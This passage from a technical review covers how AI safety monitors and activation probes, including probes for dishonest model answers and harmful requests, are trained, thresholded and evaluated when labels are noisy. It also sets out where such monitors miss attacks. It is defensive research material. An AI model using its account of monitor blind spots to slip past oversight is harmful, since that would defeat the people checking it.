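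The algorithm uses separate parts of the labelled negatives to train the classifier, supply candidate thresholds and estimate the correction. It then picks the lowest threshold whose corrected rate is within the limit after allowing for sampling error.

Yao and colleagues tested the correction on 4,601 emails, flipping training labels so that 5% of each labelled group was wrong. They allowed a 10% chance that the false positive rate would exceed 10%. The correction reduced the share of spam that logistic regression missed from 27.2% to 20.5%, and the share that random forests missed from 15.2% to 12.0%. The false positive rate exceeded 10% in 8% of runs for both methods.

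The correction is risky if the team overestimates the noise. In a simulation with the same limits and 2,000 examples in each labelled group, both contamination shares were really 5%:

| Assumed contamination | Runs that exceeded the limit | Average miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 26.8% |
| 3% | 0.5% | 23.0% |
| 5% (correct) | 8.7% | 20.1% |
| 7% | 46.2% | 17.4% |

Estimates that are right on average aren't safe either, because some are too high. Yao and colleagues therefore ask experts for a deliberately low estimate. Overestimating matters even more when the limit on false positives is strict. If a team with a limit of 0.1% assumes that b is 0.5% when it is really 0.4%, a probe that catches nearly every attack could seem to meet the limit with an actual false positive rate of 0.2%.

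The share of mislabeled examples under each label can't be inferred from noisy data without further assumptions. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (Zhang, Tian and Li, 2026) shows that the same data could come from fewer label errors and distinctive attacks, or from more label errors and attacks that look more like harmless examples. The paper resolves the ambiguity by assuming that logistic regression would be exactly the right model if the labels were clean, then estimates the noise and the classifier together.

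In a simulation that satisfied this assumption, with 5% contamination and a 5% limit on the false positive rate, the new method had an average false positive rate of 5.0% and missed 27.8% of positives. Ignoring the noise lowered the false positive rate to 1.7% but raised the share of missed positives to 45.9%. The method of Yao and colleagues, when given the true contamination shares, had a false positive rate of 3.9% and missed 31.9% of positives. Its false positive rate was lower than the new method's because it is designed to stay below the limit in nearly every run, while the new method is designed only to be close to it. When the data violated the assumption, the new method's average false positive rate rose as high as 6.3%.

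Zhang and colleagues also report that when the older method has only rough bounds on the contamination, it does no better than ignoring the noise. But their printed formulas for those bounds always give zero contamination, which would explain the result. Both methods assume that hidden attacks resemble known ones, so neither can correct for a new kind of attack that appears only in the supposedly harmless data.

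### Training on a handful of positives

When harms are rare, teams also have few positives to train on. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether having many negatives can compensate. They trained some probes on Gemma-2-9b's activations to detect spam and others on Llama-3.3-70B's activations to detect dishonest answers on the MASK benchmark. Each training set had one to ten positives and either the same number of negatives or many more (1,750 for spam and 340 for MASK). The test sets had equal numbers of positives and negatives.

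For the five probe designs with the highest AUROC, the extra negatives raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on MASK. At a false positive rate of 1%, the true positive rate rose by 9.3 and 3.4 percentage points, respectively. With 50 to 150 positives, the AUROC gain almost disappeared. The benefit also didn't clearly carry over to spam text messages, where AUROC rose by 0.012 but the true positive rate at the same threshold fell by 3.1 points. Tyagi and Heimersheim note that spam is a simple concept for a modern model, so success there doesn't guarantee success with complex misalignment.

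These datasets had reliable negatives, but a team looking for rare misalignment would probably use transcripts that nobody had checked. If 0.5% of 1,750 negatives were hidden positives, that would be about nine, more than the number of known positives in many of these experiments.

The nine hidden positives might still do little harm in training. They would shrink the difference-in-means direction by only 0.5%. Tyagi and Heimersheim's linear probes use logistic regression that gives both classes equal total weight. With five known positives, each counts as much as 350 negatives, so the nine hidden positives together would have less than 3% of the weight of one known positive. However, Gemma's activations have more dimensions than there are examples, so the probe could memorise the wrong labels, which might do more damage than their small weight suggests.

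The same nine examples would distort the threshold far more. A 1% limit on false positives allows 17 alarms on 1,750 examples labeled negative, and with a good probe about half of those alarms would be for mislabeled positives. A 0.1% limit allows only one alarm, so the threshold would have to be so high that the probe would miss most positives of that kind.

For training, a wrong label among the positives is much more serious than one among the negatives. If one of the five known positives is really negative, it has 350 times the weight of a mislabelled negative, and the other four are too few to average out its peculiarities. Any synthetic positives generated from it could repeat the error. A team with limited time to check labels should therefore check every positive before training and the highest-scoring negatives before setting the threshold.

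## How can a monitor's true error be bounded when its labels are imperfect?

The bounds on a monitor's true error depend on what the team knows about the wrong labels. Suppose a test set has 100 conversations labelled harmful, all correctly, and 10,000 labelled harmless, some of which may be attacks. The monitor flags 90 of the 100 and 200 of the 10,000. If 1% of the harmless labels are wrong, and the hidden attacks are as easy to detect as the known ones, the monitor catches 90% of all attacks. If the team knows only that at most 1% are wrong, the monitor may catch as few as 45% of the attacks, if there are 100 hidden attacks and it misses them all, or as many as 95%, if it flags them all.

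### Known contamination and unrelated errors

When the mislabelled examples are typical of their true class, each measured rate is a mixture of the two true rates, as in the previous section. Let m₁ be the flagged share of the labelled positives and m₀ the flagged share of the labelled negatives. Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, solve the two mixture equations for the true rates:

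TPR = ((1 − b)m₁ − a·m₀) / (1 − a − b)

FPR = ((1 − a)m₀ − b·m₁) / (1 − a − b)

The threshold correction by Yao and colleagues is the equation for FPR in another form. In the example, a = 0, b = 0.01, m₁ = 0.90 and m₀ = 0.02. The true positive rate is 90%, and the actual false positive rate is (0.02 − 0.009)/0.99, or 1.1% instead of the measured 2%. Of the 200 apparent false alarms, about 90 are really attacks that the monitor caught.

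The team can use that last number to check its assumptions. If people review the 200 alarms and find only 20 attacks, then either b is well below 1% or the hidden attacks are harder to detect than the known ones. Because a false positive rate can't be negative, b also can't exceed m₀/m₁, which is 2.2% here. Even within that limit, the estimate is sensitive to b. Raising b from 1% to 2% lowers the estimated false positive rate from 1.1% to 0.2%.

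If a team knows the labeller's flip rates α and β instead of the contamination shares, it can convert one into the other with a formula from epidemiology. The Rogan–Gladen correction estimates how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If π is the true share of positives and p the share that test positive, then p = (1 − β)π + α(1 − π), and so

π = (p − α) / (1 − α − β)

The reviewers in the first section, with α = 0.1 and β = 0.3, labelled 40% of answers deceptive. The formula gives π = 0.3/0.6 = 50%, which matches the true rate. The contamination shares are then a = α(1 − π)/p = 12.5% and b = βπ/(1 − p) = 25%.

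*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* notes that the formula fails when a positive result is equally likely for true cases and non-cases, because the denominator is then zero. The formula is also fragile when positives are rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses it to correct GPT-5.4's judgments of whether pairs of review comments were similar. On 164 pairs that people had also labelled, GPT-5.4 correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 others, so its false positive rate, α, was about 3.2%. If it marked 10% of a large set as similar, the corrected share would be 8.1%. But three errors in 94 are compatible with an α from about 0.7% to 9%, so a team using such a judge to measure a harm that affects 0.5% of conversations would learn almost nothing. The correction also assumes that the judge has the same error rates across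 all 65,704 pairs in the study, as the paper acknowledges.

### Adding a random gold sample

Few teams know how their label errors are distributed, but most can pay for a few hundred careful labels. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) combines a small set of gold labels with a large set of cheap ones. The gold set shows how far the cheap labels are off on average, and the method adjusts the overall estimate by that amount:

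estimate = average judge label on the large set + average of (gold label − judge label) on the gold set

The judge's mistakes can follow any pattern. Even a judge that calls all harmful fiction benign does not bias the estimate, because a random gold sample contains such fiction in the right proportion. The gold sample must be random and come from the same data as the judge's labels.

Suppose a monitor has raised 1,100 alarms and the team wants to know what share are real. People label a random 100 and find 55 real attacks. An LLM judge marks 60 of the same 100 as attacks, of which 52 are real and eight are false alarms. The judge marks 62% of the other 1,000 alarms as attacks.

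| Method | Estimated share of real alarms | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's labels, uncorrected | 62% | 1.5, but biased |
| 100 gold labels alone | 55% | 5.0 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 57.6% | 4.4 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 57% | 3.6 |
| PPI++ | 56.4% | 3.3 |

*PPI++* (Angelopoulos et al., 2023) adds a weight on the judge's labels and tunes it to the data. A weight of zero ignores the judge, and a weight of one gives ordinary prediction-powered inference. The best weight here is 0.72. According to the paper, tuning the weight is essentially never worse than using either extreme. The order of the last three rows is typical. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples, and that PPI++ with the best weight matches the most efficient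 estimator for yes-or-no labels.

#### How many gold labels does a judge save?

With unlimited judge labels, PPI++ makes each gold label as informative as 1/(1 − ρ²) gold labels used alone, where ρ is the correlation between judge and gold labels. For a judge that flags 90% of harmful conversations and 1% of harmless ones, this multiplier is about 5 if half the conversations are harmful. It falls to about 1.4 if only 0.5% are harmful, because most of the conversations the judge flags are then false alarms. A good judge therefore saves less labelling when harmful conversations are rare, which is also when gold positives are hardest to find.

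*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves more generally that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method that removes the judge's bias can cut the number of gold labels needed by more than half. The result covers classifiers, so it applies to using a judge to measure a probe's accuracy. In the paper's experiments on two language-model benchmarks, the number of gold labels needed fell by more than half only when a leading model judged much weaker ones. The paper also shows that high agreement with people doesn't guarantee a small bias. A judge that agrees with the gold labels 95% of the time can still overestimate or underestimate accuracy by five percentage points if all its mistakes go the same way.

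Rogan–Gladen can give a higher-variance estimate than using the same human labels directly, without the judge. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on a benchmark of how often people prefer one chatbot's answers to another's. The human labels alone gave lower variance with all seven judges they tried on it. By their formula, a judge that is 95% accurate on both classes helps only if the true share of positives is between 6% and 94%. If the share is 1%, the judge must be about 99% accurate to help.

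A team has to decide how many gold labels to buy before it sees the results. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for this, and warns that treating a model's predictions as gold labels makes the required sample look smaller than it is.

#### When the correction itself goes wrong

Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen estimator despite its higher variance because it can correct for a change in the share of positives. Suppose a judge recognises 90% of positives and 70% of negatives, and the team measured its errors on data in which 75% of examples were positive. The false positives and false negatives cancel on that data, so prediction-powered inference makes no adjustment. On new data with 50% positives, the judge labels 60% as positive, and prediction-powered inference leaves that estimate unchanged. Rogan–Gladen gives the correct 50%, as long as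 the judge's error rates within each class haven't changed.

Those rates often change. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared the accuracy of two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions, with Mistral Large as the judge. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. A Rogan–Gladen estimate that used one set of judge error rates for both models put Gemma's accuracy 33 points lower (95% interval 19 to 49 points lower).

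The cause was a difference in 1 − α − β, the quantity that the correction divides by. It was 0.38 for the judge on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so the judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Dividing by a small number also magnifies any error in the estimates of α and β. PPI++, with separate gold labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 15 points, and the interval of 6 to 24 points did not contain the true value. Even on mathematics questions, where the judge's error rates didn't differ significantly between the models, the shared correction put Gemma 9 points behind when the two were practically tied. A team that compares monitors on different models should therefore measure its judge's error rates separately on each model.

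The judge's error rates can also vary between kinds of content within one dataset. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's true and false positive rates into the estimate and allows them to differ between groups of outputs. Measuring separate rates for fiction, for example, would require enough gold labels on fiction.

#### Showing that an error rate is below a limit

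Sometimes a team needs only to show that an error rate is acceptable. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that certifies a system only if there is strong evidence that its failure rate is below a chosen limit. Suppose at most 10% of a monitor's alarms may be false. People label 200 alarms and find that 20 are false. An automated judge recognises 18 of those 20, but also wrongly marks nine of the 180 real alarms as false. The judge then labels another 10,000 alarms.

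If exactly 10% of the alarms were false, the judge would mark 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.10 = 13.5% of them as false. To keep the chance of wrongly certifying such a monitor at 5%, the test sets the cut-off lower, at 10.8%, which corresponds to a true share of 6.8%. Most of the gap between 6.8% and 10% comes from the small gold set. If the team knew the judge's error rates exactly, a true share of 9.3% would pass. With the 200 human labels alone, the cut-off for the true share would be about 6.5%, so the 10,000 judge labels add very little. Feng and colleagues found a similar gap in all the practical methods they compared, using 100 human labels and 10,000 from the judge. Their test was also less likely than prediction-powered inference to certify a safe system, which they accept because their method shows how good the judge is.

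### A limit on the number of wrong labels and nothing else

A team can still calculate the worst case for its monitor's true error when it has no random gold sample and no reason to think that the monitor's mistakes are unrelated to the labeller's. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) credits Horowitz and Manski (1995) with showing that an average can be bounded even when some of the data are arbitrarily wrong. The bound is useful only if the team can put a ceiling on the share of errors, as *Skip sequencing* (2008) notes.

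For a yes-or-no quantity, if a monitor's measured accuracy is P and at most a share λ of the test labels are wrong, its true accuracy is between P − λ and P + λ. The faulty probe described earlier, which classified all harmful fiction as benign, had a measured accuracy of 97.6% on a test set with 5.6% wrong labels, so its true accuracy had to be between 92% and 100%. It was 92%, the lower bound, because the probe repeated all of the judge's mistakes.

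If the label errors are unrelated to whether the monitor is right, the interval narrows to between (P − λ)/(1 − λ) and P/(1 − λ). With P = 92% and λ = 5%, the interval is 91.6% to 96.8%, compared with 87% to 97% without the assumption. *Lee Bounds for Random Objects* (2026) describes the bounds for this case as sharp, meaning no narrower interval is valid without further assumptions.

Recall, the share of all harmful conversations that the monitor flags, has a much wider interval when harm is rare. In the opening example, let h be the number of attacks hidden among the 10,000 labelled negatives. Recall is lowest if the monitor missed all of them and highest if it flagged all of them:

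90 / (100 + h) ≤ recall ≤ (90 + h) / (100 + h)

With h = 100, the limits are 90/200 = 45% and 190/200 = 95%. The true false positive rate varies much less, from 1.0% to 2.0%, because 100 conversations are a small part of 10,000.

Recall can reach the upper limit only if the monitor flagged at least h of the labelled negatives. If it had flagged only ten, it could have caught at most ten hidden attacks, and recall could not exceed 100/110, or 91%. The same effect caps a strict monitor's detection rate at t/b.

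#### Known labeller, unknown overlap

When medical researchers evaluate a new test against an imperfect older one, they know roughly how often the older test is wrong, but not whether the new one fails on the same patients. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (Obradović, 2022) derives the narrowest possible bounds on the new test's true error rates from this information.

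In his simplest example, the older test is 90% accurate on both sick and healthy people, and the two tests disagree on 10% of patients, so the new test appears 90% accurate when judged against the older one. If the older test is wrong in every disagreement, the new test is perfect. If the new test is wrong in every disagreement and also repeats all the older test's mistakes, it is only 80% accurate.

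Obradović applied the bounds to a widely used COVID-19 antigen test. In the final results of the manufacturer's study, the test missed 15.4% of the infections that laboratory PCR tests detected. If PCR missed 10% of infections and gave no false positives, the antigen test's true miss rate was between 20% and 23.9%. The range is narrow because very few people who tested negative on PCR tested positive on the antigen test, so the antigen test must have missed most of the infections that PCR missed.

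He also considers a weaker assumption than full overlap: when the older test is wrong, the new one is at least as likely to repeat the mistake as to avoid it. This is plausible when both tests use the same kind of swab, or when a probe is trained on labels from the same judge that labelled its test set. In the opening example, the monitor would then have missed at least half of the hidden attacks, and its recall would be between 45% and the measured 90%.

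### How large an audit has to be

The ceiling of 100 hidden attacks has to come from somewhere, and a random audit can supply it. If a share r of the labelled negatives is harmful, the chance of finding none in n random ones is about (1 − r)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. An audit of 300 that finds no attack therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that at most about 1% are harmful. For the opening example, this gives:

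| Labelled negatives audited, with no attack found | Attacks that may still be hidden | Lowest possible recall | Highest possible recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100 | 45% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 30 | 69% | 92% |
| 3,000 | 10 | 82% | 91% |

The 3/n rule is slightly too cautious for large audits because it doesn't account for the sample being a large share of a finite set. If an audit checks 3,000 of the 10,000 and finds no attacks, the exact upper limit is eight hidden attacks, and the lowest possible recall is 83%. Finding even one attack in a sample of 300 raises the limit to about 157 and lowers the minimum recall to 35%.

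Lawyers have the same problem when they must show that a search of company files found nearly all the relevant documents. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, warns that a small sample of the unretrieved documents may contain nothing relevant, which suggests perfect recall. In one of his examples, a search retrieves 1,000 relevant documents and misses 3,000 among the 100,000 it does not retrieve, so its recall is 25%. A sample of 100 unretrieved documents contains no relevant ones about 5% of the time, and the estimated recall is then 100%. Averaged over all samples, the estimate is 31%. Webber points out that people who evaluate their own searches have an incentive to take small samples, which are less likely to reveal a miss. Reporting a confidence interval removes this incentive, because a smaller sample produces a wider interval.

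Webber samples the retrieved and unretrieved documents separately, and it helps to separate a monitor's flagged and unflagged conversations in the same way. In the example, only 200 of the labelled negatives were flagged, so the team can review them all. Suppose 60 turn out to be attacks. The monitor has then caught 150 of 160 known attacks, and the only uncertainty is about the 9,800 conversations it didn't flag. If a random sample of 300 of those contains no attacks, up to about 100 may still be hidden in the 9,800, and recall is between 150/260 and 150/160, or 58% to 94%. The extra 200 labels raise the lower limit by 13 percentage points. Further labels should go to the unflagged conversations, because only attacks hidden there can lower recall.

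All these ranges apply only to the test set. Even if every label were correct, detecting 90 of 100 attacks would be consistent with a recall of 83% to 94% on further attacks of the same kind. The ranges also depend on how the team put the test set together. If the 100 known attacks came from hired testers and the 10,000 other conversations came from ordinary traffic, the result is the recall on that mixture.

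### What the bounds leave out

Every bound so far treats the gold labels as correct. If the auditors recognise only half of the attacks they read, then after an audit of 3,000 that finds nothing, there could be up to 20 hidden attacks instead of ten, and the lower bound on recall falls from 82% to 75%. If they never recognise one type of attack, no audit is large enough to reveal it, just as more training labels can't remove the irreducible error ε. Obradović discusses the resulting regress, in which measuring the accuracy of the reference requires another reference whose accuracy is also uncertain. In medicine, other evidence such as autopsies can sometimes resolve this. A safety team can mix known attacks into the audit and count how many the auditors miss, but this only measures the miss rate for attacks the team already knows how to write.

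These methods also cannot detect aliasing, because it involves no wrong labels. An audit of Jayabahu's ally trials would have found every label correct and given a narrow interval around the probe's nearly perfect score, even though the same probe ranked the rival trials in reverse.

Finally, a bound from one dataset doesn't apply to another. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, measured how much of a probe's performance remains after a change of model and a change of data. He trained probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters to detect harmful requests, using the 450 prompts of XSTest. These prompts use the same alarming words in harmless and harmful requests, such as "kill" in requests about killing a Python process and killing a person. He then applied each probe, unchanged, to a chat model and a reasoning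 model built from the same base.

The probes performed about as well after the change of model. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, but AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On prompts from other sources, which were not in the probes' training data, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

Changing the data reduced the probes' performance much more. The base models' probes had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93 on XSTest, but 0.67 to 0.84 on prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark of requests that are harmful or merely sound harmful. A classifier that used only the text reached 0.64. At the default probability threshold of 0.5, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the harmful OR-Bench prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions, but also 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful. The reasoning models' probes flagged 38% to 68% of those benign prompts.

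Choosing the threshold on XSTest made detection on OR-Bench worse. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the harmful OR-Bench prompts. Overfitting may explain part of the drop if Tsatsos set the threshold on the same prompts used to train the probes, because a probe with thousands of weights can give its 450 training examples unusually extreme scores. The OR-Bench labels come from automated moderation and also contain errors. Still, a team that checked every XSTest label by hand and found exactly 90% recall could not have known from that result that recall on OR-Bench would be less than half as high. Tsatsos recommends recalibrating the threshold on each new dataset, which requires trustworthy labels from that dataset.

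## Which remedies for bad labels work, and when?

Remedies designed for random errors can leave patterned errors in place or make them worse, so the choice of remedy depends on whether a probe could learn the errors from the model's activations. If it couldn't, the simplest remedy is to collect more labels. But if one class is mislabeled more often than the other, the decision boundary will be in the wrong place no matter how many labels the team collects, so the team must also correct the loss or the threshold.

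### Correcting the loss for known flip rates

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, change the loss so that its average over noisy labels equals the original loss on the true labels. If ℓ₊ and ℓ₋ are the losses that a given score would receive with a positive and a negative label, the corrected losses are

corrected ℓ₊ = ((1 − α)ℓ₊ − βℓ₋) / (1 − α − β)

corrected ℓ₋ = ((1 − β)ℓ₋ − αℓ₊) / (1 − α − β)

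Suppose the reviewers have α = 0.1 and β = 0.3, and a probe gives a deceptive answer a 0.9 probability of being deceptive. The ordinary log loss is 0.11 if the reviewers label the answer deceptive and 2.30 if they label it honest. The corrected losses are −0.99 and 2.67. Since the reviewers label deceptive answers correctly 70% of the time, the average corrected loss is 0.7 × (−0.99) + 0.3 × 2.67 = 0.11, the same as the ordinary loss with a correct label.

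For logistic regression, the correction only adds a multiple of the score to the loss, so the loss stays convex, but it no longer has a lower limit. A probe with more weights than labels can fit every noisy label and push the corrected loss towards minus infinity, so it needs a penalty on large weights. The correction also makes the loss vary more from label to label. In the error bound that Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues prove, the main sampling term grows by a factor of (1 + |α − β|)/(1 − α − β). For these reviewers the factor is 2, so offsetting it takes about four times as many labels.

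The same paper offers a simpler method, which multiplies the ordinary loss by (1 + β − α)/2 for examples labelled positive and by (1 + α − β)/2 for examples labelled negative. Here the weights are 0.6 and 0.4. With equal flip rates the weights are equal, so this method changes nothing. The corrected loss can still help in that case. For example, it would restore the correct classification on Long and Servedio's four-example dataset.

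Neither method replaces the lost information. On six standard datasets with 20% of labels flipped, classifiers trained with the corrected logistic loss were 70–88% accurate. With 40% flipped, their accuracy on four of the six datasets, each with at most 1,000 examples, was within about three percentage points of the accuracy from always guessing the larger class.

#### Where the flip rates come from

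*Peer Loss Functions* (2019) describes the need to know the flip rates as a bottleneck for such methods. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues tuned the rates on noisy validation data. Deliberately misstating the rates usually changed accuracy little, but such errors matter much more under a strict limit on false positives.

*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) notes that other methods estimate the rates directly from noisy labels. One uses the formula η̃ = α + (1 − α − β)η, which implies that an example that is certainly positive is labeled positive with probability 1 − β, and one that is certainly negative with probability α. For the reviewers above, a well-calibrated probe's probabilities would therefore run from 0.1 to 0.7. An overconfident probe would make the labels look cleaner than they are. Gold labels are more dependable. With 250 true positives and 250 true negatives,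 the standard errors for β and α would be about three and two percentage points.

Correcting for average flip rates doesn't help with patterned errors. Suppose a judge labels 10,000 requests, of which 800 are harmful fiction, 800 are harmless fiction, and the other 8,400 are split evenly between harmful and harmless. As before, the judge's only mistake is to label 70% of the harmful fiction benign. The average α is 0 and the average β is 11.2%, so the correction moves the boundary on the noisy probability from 0.5 to 0.444. Harmful fiction has a noisy probability of 0.3, so the corrected probe still misses all of it.

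Loss correction can also increase a network's error on rare inputs. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (Liu, 2021) proves that there is a substantial chance of this when the network memorises its labels, although correction probably helps on inputs that appear often. For example, suppose 40% of labels are wrong and an input appears three times. There is a 29% chance that exactly two of its labels are wrong. A network that memorised them would give the wrong class a probability of 67%, and the correction would raise this to 100%.

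Some input-dependent errors need no correction if only the ranking of examples matters. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* proves that, under some further conditions, when errors are most common on borderline examples and rarer on either side, the probability of being labeled positive ranks examples in the same order as the true probability of being positive. A sufficiently flexible probe with enough labels would then reach the best possible AUROC, though its threshold could still be wrong.

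### Combining several annotators

If three annotators are each wrong 13% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is wrong 4.6% of the time. The 1979 Dawid–Skene model improves on a majority vote by giving each annotator their own flip rates. It alternates between computing the flip rates from its current estimates of the true labels and updating those estimates with the new rates. If an annotator mislabels a fraction α of negatives and a fraction β of positives, their positive vote multiplies the odds that an example is positive by (1 − β)/α, and their negative vote multiplies them by β/(1 − α).

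Suppose one annotator is wrong 5% of the time and two others are each wrong 30% of the time, whatever the true class. The most accurate annotator labels an answer deceptive, and the other two label it honest. If the two classes are equally common, the odds that the answer is deceptive are (0.95/0.05) × (0.30/0.70)² ≈ 3.5 to 1, or a probability of about 78%, even though the majority label is "honest".

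The model needs at least three annotators. Three yes-or-no votes can form eight patterns, and the frequencies of those patterns give seven independent numbers. That is exactly enough to estimate six flip rates, two per annotator, and the share of positives. Two annotators give only three independent numbers for five unknowns.

When unlabelled examples are plentiful, labelling new ones improves a training set more than collecting repeated votes on the same ones. With random errors at a rate of 13%, 10,000 examples labelled once are equivalent to about 5,500 clean labels. Using the same number of labels to take a majority vote of three on each of 3,333 examples gives the equivalent of only 2,700. At any rate of random error, majority votes of three give at most 75% of the clean-label equivalent of single labels on new examples. Repeated votes make more sense for test sets, where accuracy matters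 more than quantity, and for rare positives, where there are few new examples to label.

The Dawid–Skene model assumes that annotators err independently given the true label. If two judges built on the same language model both label harmful fiction benign and a careful person labels it harmful, Dawid–Skene may assign the person a low reliability.

### Removing suspect labels

Confident learning is a method for finding individual wrong labels. The team splits the data into, say, five parts and predicts the labels in each part with a probe trained on the other four, so no example's own label affects its prediction. Each label's threshold is the average probability that the probes give that label on the examples that carry it. An example is suspect if its probability for the opposite label reaches that label's threshold.

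This works best on isolated mistakes in familiar content. It can't distinguish a harmless request labelled harmful by accident from an attack unlike any other in the data. Suppose 1,000 requests labelled as attacks include 50 harmless ones and 20 genuine attacks of a new type, and the probe gives all 70 a 98% chance of being harmless. A 97% threshold would flag them all. Deleting them raises the accuracy of the "attack" labels from 95% to 100%, but removes every example of the new attack.

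Cleaning can also strengthen a pattern of errors. In the fiction example, the judge correctly labelled 240 harmful stories and mislabelled 560 as harmless. An ideal probe trained on these labels gives each of the 800 stories a 30% chance of being harmful. A rule that removes every label that differs from the probe's prediction would delete the 240 correct labels and keep the 560 wrong ones. Confident learning has stricter thresholds, about 0.96 and 0.97 here, so it would flag neither group.

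Some filters deliberately remove difficult positives. Tyagi and Heimersheim kept a spam email only if the model classified it as spam when prompted, because they wanted to test whether probes detect what the model knows. If the probe were meant to detect all spam, this filter would discard the spam that the model misclassifies.

Having people review suspect labels is therefore safer than deleting them automatically. Flagging can still save reviewers a lot of work. For example, one sparse-autoencoder feature helped reveal mislabelled sentences in CoLA.

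#### Evidence from patterned errors

Experiments on BERT, an early language model, show how much the effectiveness of these methods depends on the kind of error. In *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022) retrained the whole model to classify texts, using labels that were either randomly corrupted or assigned by simple rules. One rule used a list of African countries and capitals to assign news to the topic "Africa".

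When 70% of the labels in a four-topic news dataset were randomly wrong, accuracy fell by only about ten percentage points. On Hausa news, where rules assigned the labels and got 50% of them wrong, accuracy fell by up to 35 points. The researchers then tried four ways of handling noise, including a correction that used the true label-flip rates. The best improved accuracy by less than four points with random errors and less than 1.5 points with the rules' errors, and some reduced it.

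The experiment also suggests why cleaning fails. BERT's loss on each example separated wrong labels from correct ones with an AUROC above 0.9 when the errors were random, but much less well when they came from rules. BERT learned the rules' mistakes about as quickly as their correct labels.

More recent evidence also shows that patterned errors do more damage than random ones. In *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini sort books into 12 history categories. It got 32% of the labels wrong, for example by filing *Islam: A Concise Introduction* under "Middle East" instead of "World". A classifier trained on these labels was 66.5% accurate, compared with 82.4% when the same share of labels was randomly wrong and 83.2% when all were correct. The classifier was a graph network, which also uses links between books, so the gap may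 be larger or smaller for probes.

None of these experiments tested noise-handling methods on a language model's frozen activations. The closest evidence is the image experiment described earlier, in which ignoring the noise usually beat specialised methods.

### Gold labels where the judge is unreliable

Correcting patterned errors requires information from outside the noisy labels. A small number of gold labels is most useful on the content the judge handles badly, and disagreements between the judge and the probe can help to locate that content. In the fiction example, the judge and the probe disagree on the 240 harmful stories that the judge labelled correctly. Checking only those stories would reveal no labelling mistakes, but because they are all fiction, they point the team to the judge's other labels on fiction.

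The team should then relabel a random sample of all the fiction. In a sample of 500 stories, about 250 would be harmful, and the judge would have mislabelled about 175 of those, so β for fiction is about 70%, while α is close to zero. Since α and β sum to less than 1, the team can use the corrected loss with these rates on fiction and leave the other labels unchanged.

If the judge had called all harmful fiction benign, β would be 1 and the correction would divide by zero. The probe would also have learned to agree with the judge on every story, leaving no disagreements to investigate. A second judge of a different kind, such as a person or a model from another developer, could reveal the problem. Because even very different judges share some mistakes, the team should also relabel a random sample of everything else.

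When gold labelling finds only a few positives, a language model can write variations of them. In Tyagi and Heimersheim's spam experiment, doubling the number of positives this way raised AUROC by 0.026 and the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate by 10.4 percentage points. This was about as useful as doubling the number of real positives. Multiplying the positives by ten or twenty with generated variations made the probes worse, possibly because they started to learn the writing model's style.

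#### Minimal pairs

Minimal pairs prevent a probe from using a misleading cue by putting the cue in both classes. In a difference-in-means probe, the weights are the average difference between paired activations, so anything that contributes equally to both cancels out. For example, if every harmful story has a harmless version, the probe can't separate them by detecting fiction.

Wu and Wei used Claude to write such pairs. In one pair, the harmful request is for a home printer that can produce convincing £20 notes, and the harmless one is for a printer that can produce convincing stage money. They tracked words that kept appearing on one side and made later pairs use them on the other, so that the label couldn't be guessed from individual words. The labels still depend on how well Claude judges which requests are harmless.

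The same principle applies to whole situations when two properties share labels. For instance, Jayabahu's probe tracked the truth once its training data included rivals as well as allies.

### Learning from groups of tokens

When a whole exchange is labeled "harmful", the label is correct for the tokens as a group even though it is wrong for most of them individually. A team can therefore calculate one loss for the group instead of copying the label to every token. Cunningham and colleagues' probe does something similar by giving most weight to the most suspicious passages, but a few alarming words can then determine the result. It flagged a novelist who asked whether "Neo-Ebola" was a good name for a fictional disease.

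He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, try to make the probe rely on more of the text. Their method averages each token's linear-probe score with those of the 15 tokens before it to get a window score. During training, it averages the eight highest window scores in an exchange and applies the logistic loss to the result, using the label for the whole exchange.

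For harmless exchanges, it also adds a penalty on uneven scores:

penalty = 0.01 · Σ pₜ(z̄ₜ − μ)² / Σ pₜ

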